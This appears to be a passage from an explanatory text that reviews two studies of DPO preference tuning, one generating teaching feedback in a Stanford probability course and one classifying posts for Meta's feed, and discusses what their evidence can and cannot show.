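*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a pipeline that collected preferences during teaching assistants' ordinary work. It was used in two offerings of a Stanford probability course, each with about 300 students. For every student answer, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments. After the first assignment, one came from a DPO-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the other from GPT-4o.

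The assistant could pick a comment, edit one or write a new one. Picking a comment produced one preference pair, while editing or writing one produced two pairs, with the assistant's text preferred to each suggestion. The researchers trained on an average of 1,408 examples per round, close to the size of the shop's file, and used the updated model for the next assignment. Each round took about seven hours on three GPUs.

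In a blind test, ten current or former members of the course staff preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%. They rated the DPO model's comments 3.13 out of 5 for insight, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the Llama model after supervised fine-tuning alone. This suggests that the preference data improved the model beyond what it learned by imitating past comments.

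In the live course, assistants usually used their own text:

| Round | Tuned Llama | GPT-4o | Assistant's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning only) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

The changes between rounds are hard to interpret because each round used different problems and a single assistant graded each problem. The table omits round 4 because a bug hid the equations in students' answers from the models. A code version field, like the one in the shop's record, makes it easy to find and exclude data affected by such a bug.

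The assistants' own text counted twice, so it was the chosen response in roughly 66% to 83% of the pairs from these rounds. The model could therefore have learned to imitate human style as well as good teaching. When GPT-4o graded the comments, it found suggestions for improvement in 16% of the DPO model's, 23% of its own and 32% of the teachers'. The study didn't measure whether students learned more.

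### User actions in Meta's feed

Meta's pipeline had far more users but less direct preference data. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people say what they want to see in a social-media feed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classifies whether each post matches the user's stated interests. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on labels from several AI judges, then used DPO on pairs based on user actions such as dismissing a post. Where users hadn't acted, the judges supplied the comparison.

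On a test set labelled by the judges, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Matching posts found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 83.8% | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.2% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 98.9% | 79.4% | 79.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of matching posts that were found with the share of reported matches that were correct. Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and DPO added 2.5 points. The judges helped label both the training data and this test, so the shared-grader problem applies.

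On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the final model had 95.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 75.1%. The published figures imply that only about 87 of them were matches, so a model that always answered "no match" would have been right about 92% of the time. The researchers didn't report a human-labelled score for the model before DPO, so this test can't show how much DPO helped.

In a live test lasting several months, the full system reduced dismissals by 1.70% and dislikes by 2.74% compared with Meta's existing feed. New feedback buttons alone produced no significant reduction in either, so the rest of the system mattered. Xu and colleagues didn't test the full system live without DPO, so DPO's effect can't be separated from the effects of searching for new posts, removing unwanted ones and changing their order.

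The Stanford study gives better evidence about preference tuning itself, while Meta's shows an effect on users but doesn't show that DPO caused it. The shop could get both kinds of evidence by comparing three assistants in its live test: version 7, version 7 fine-tuned only on the chosen replies, and version 8.
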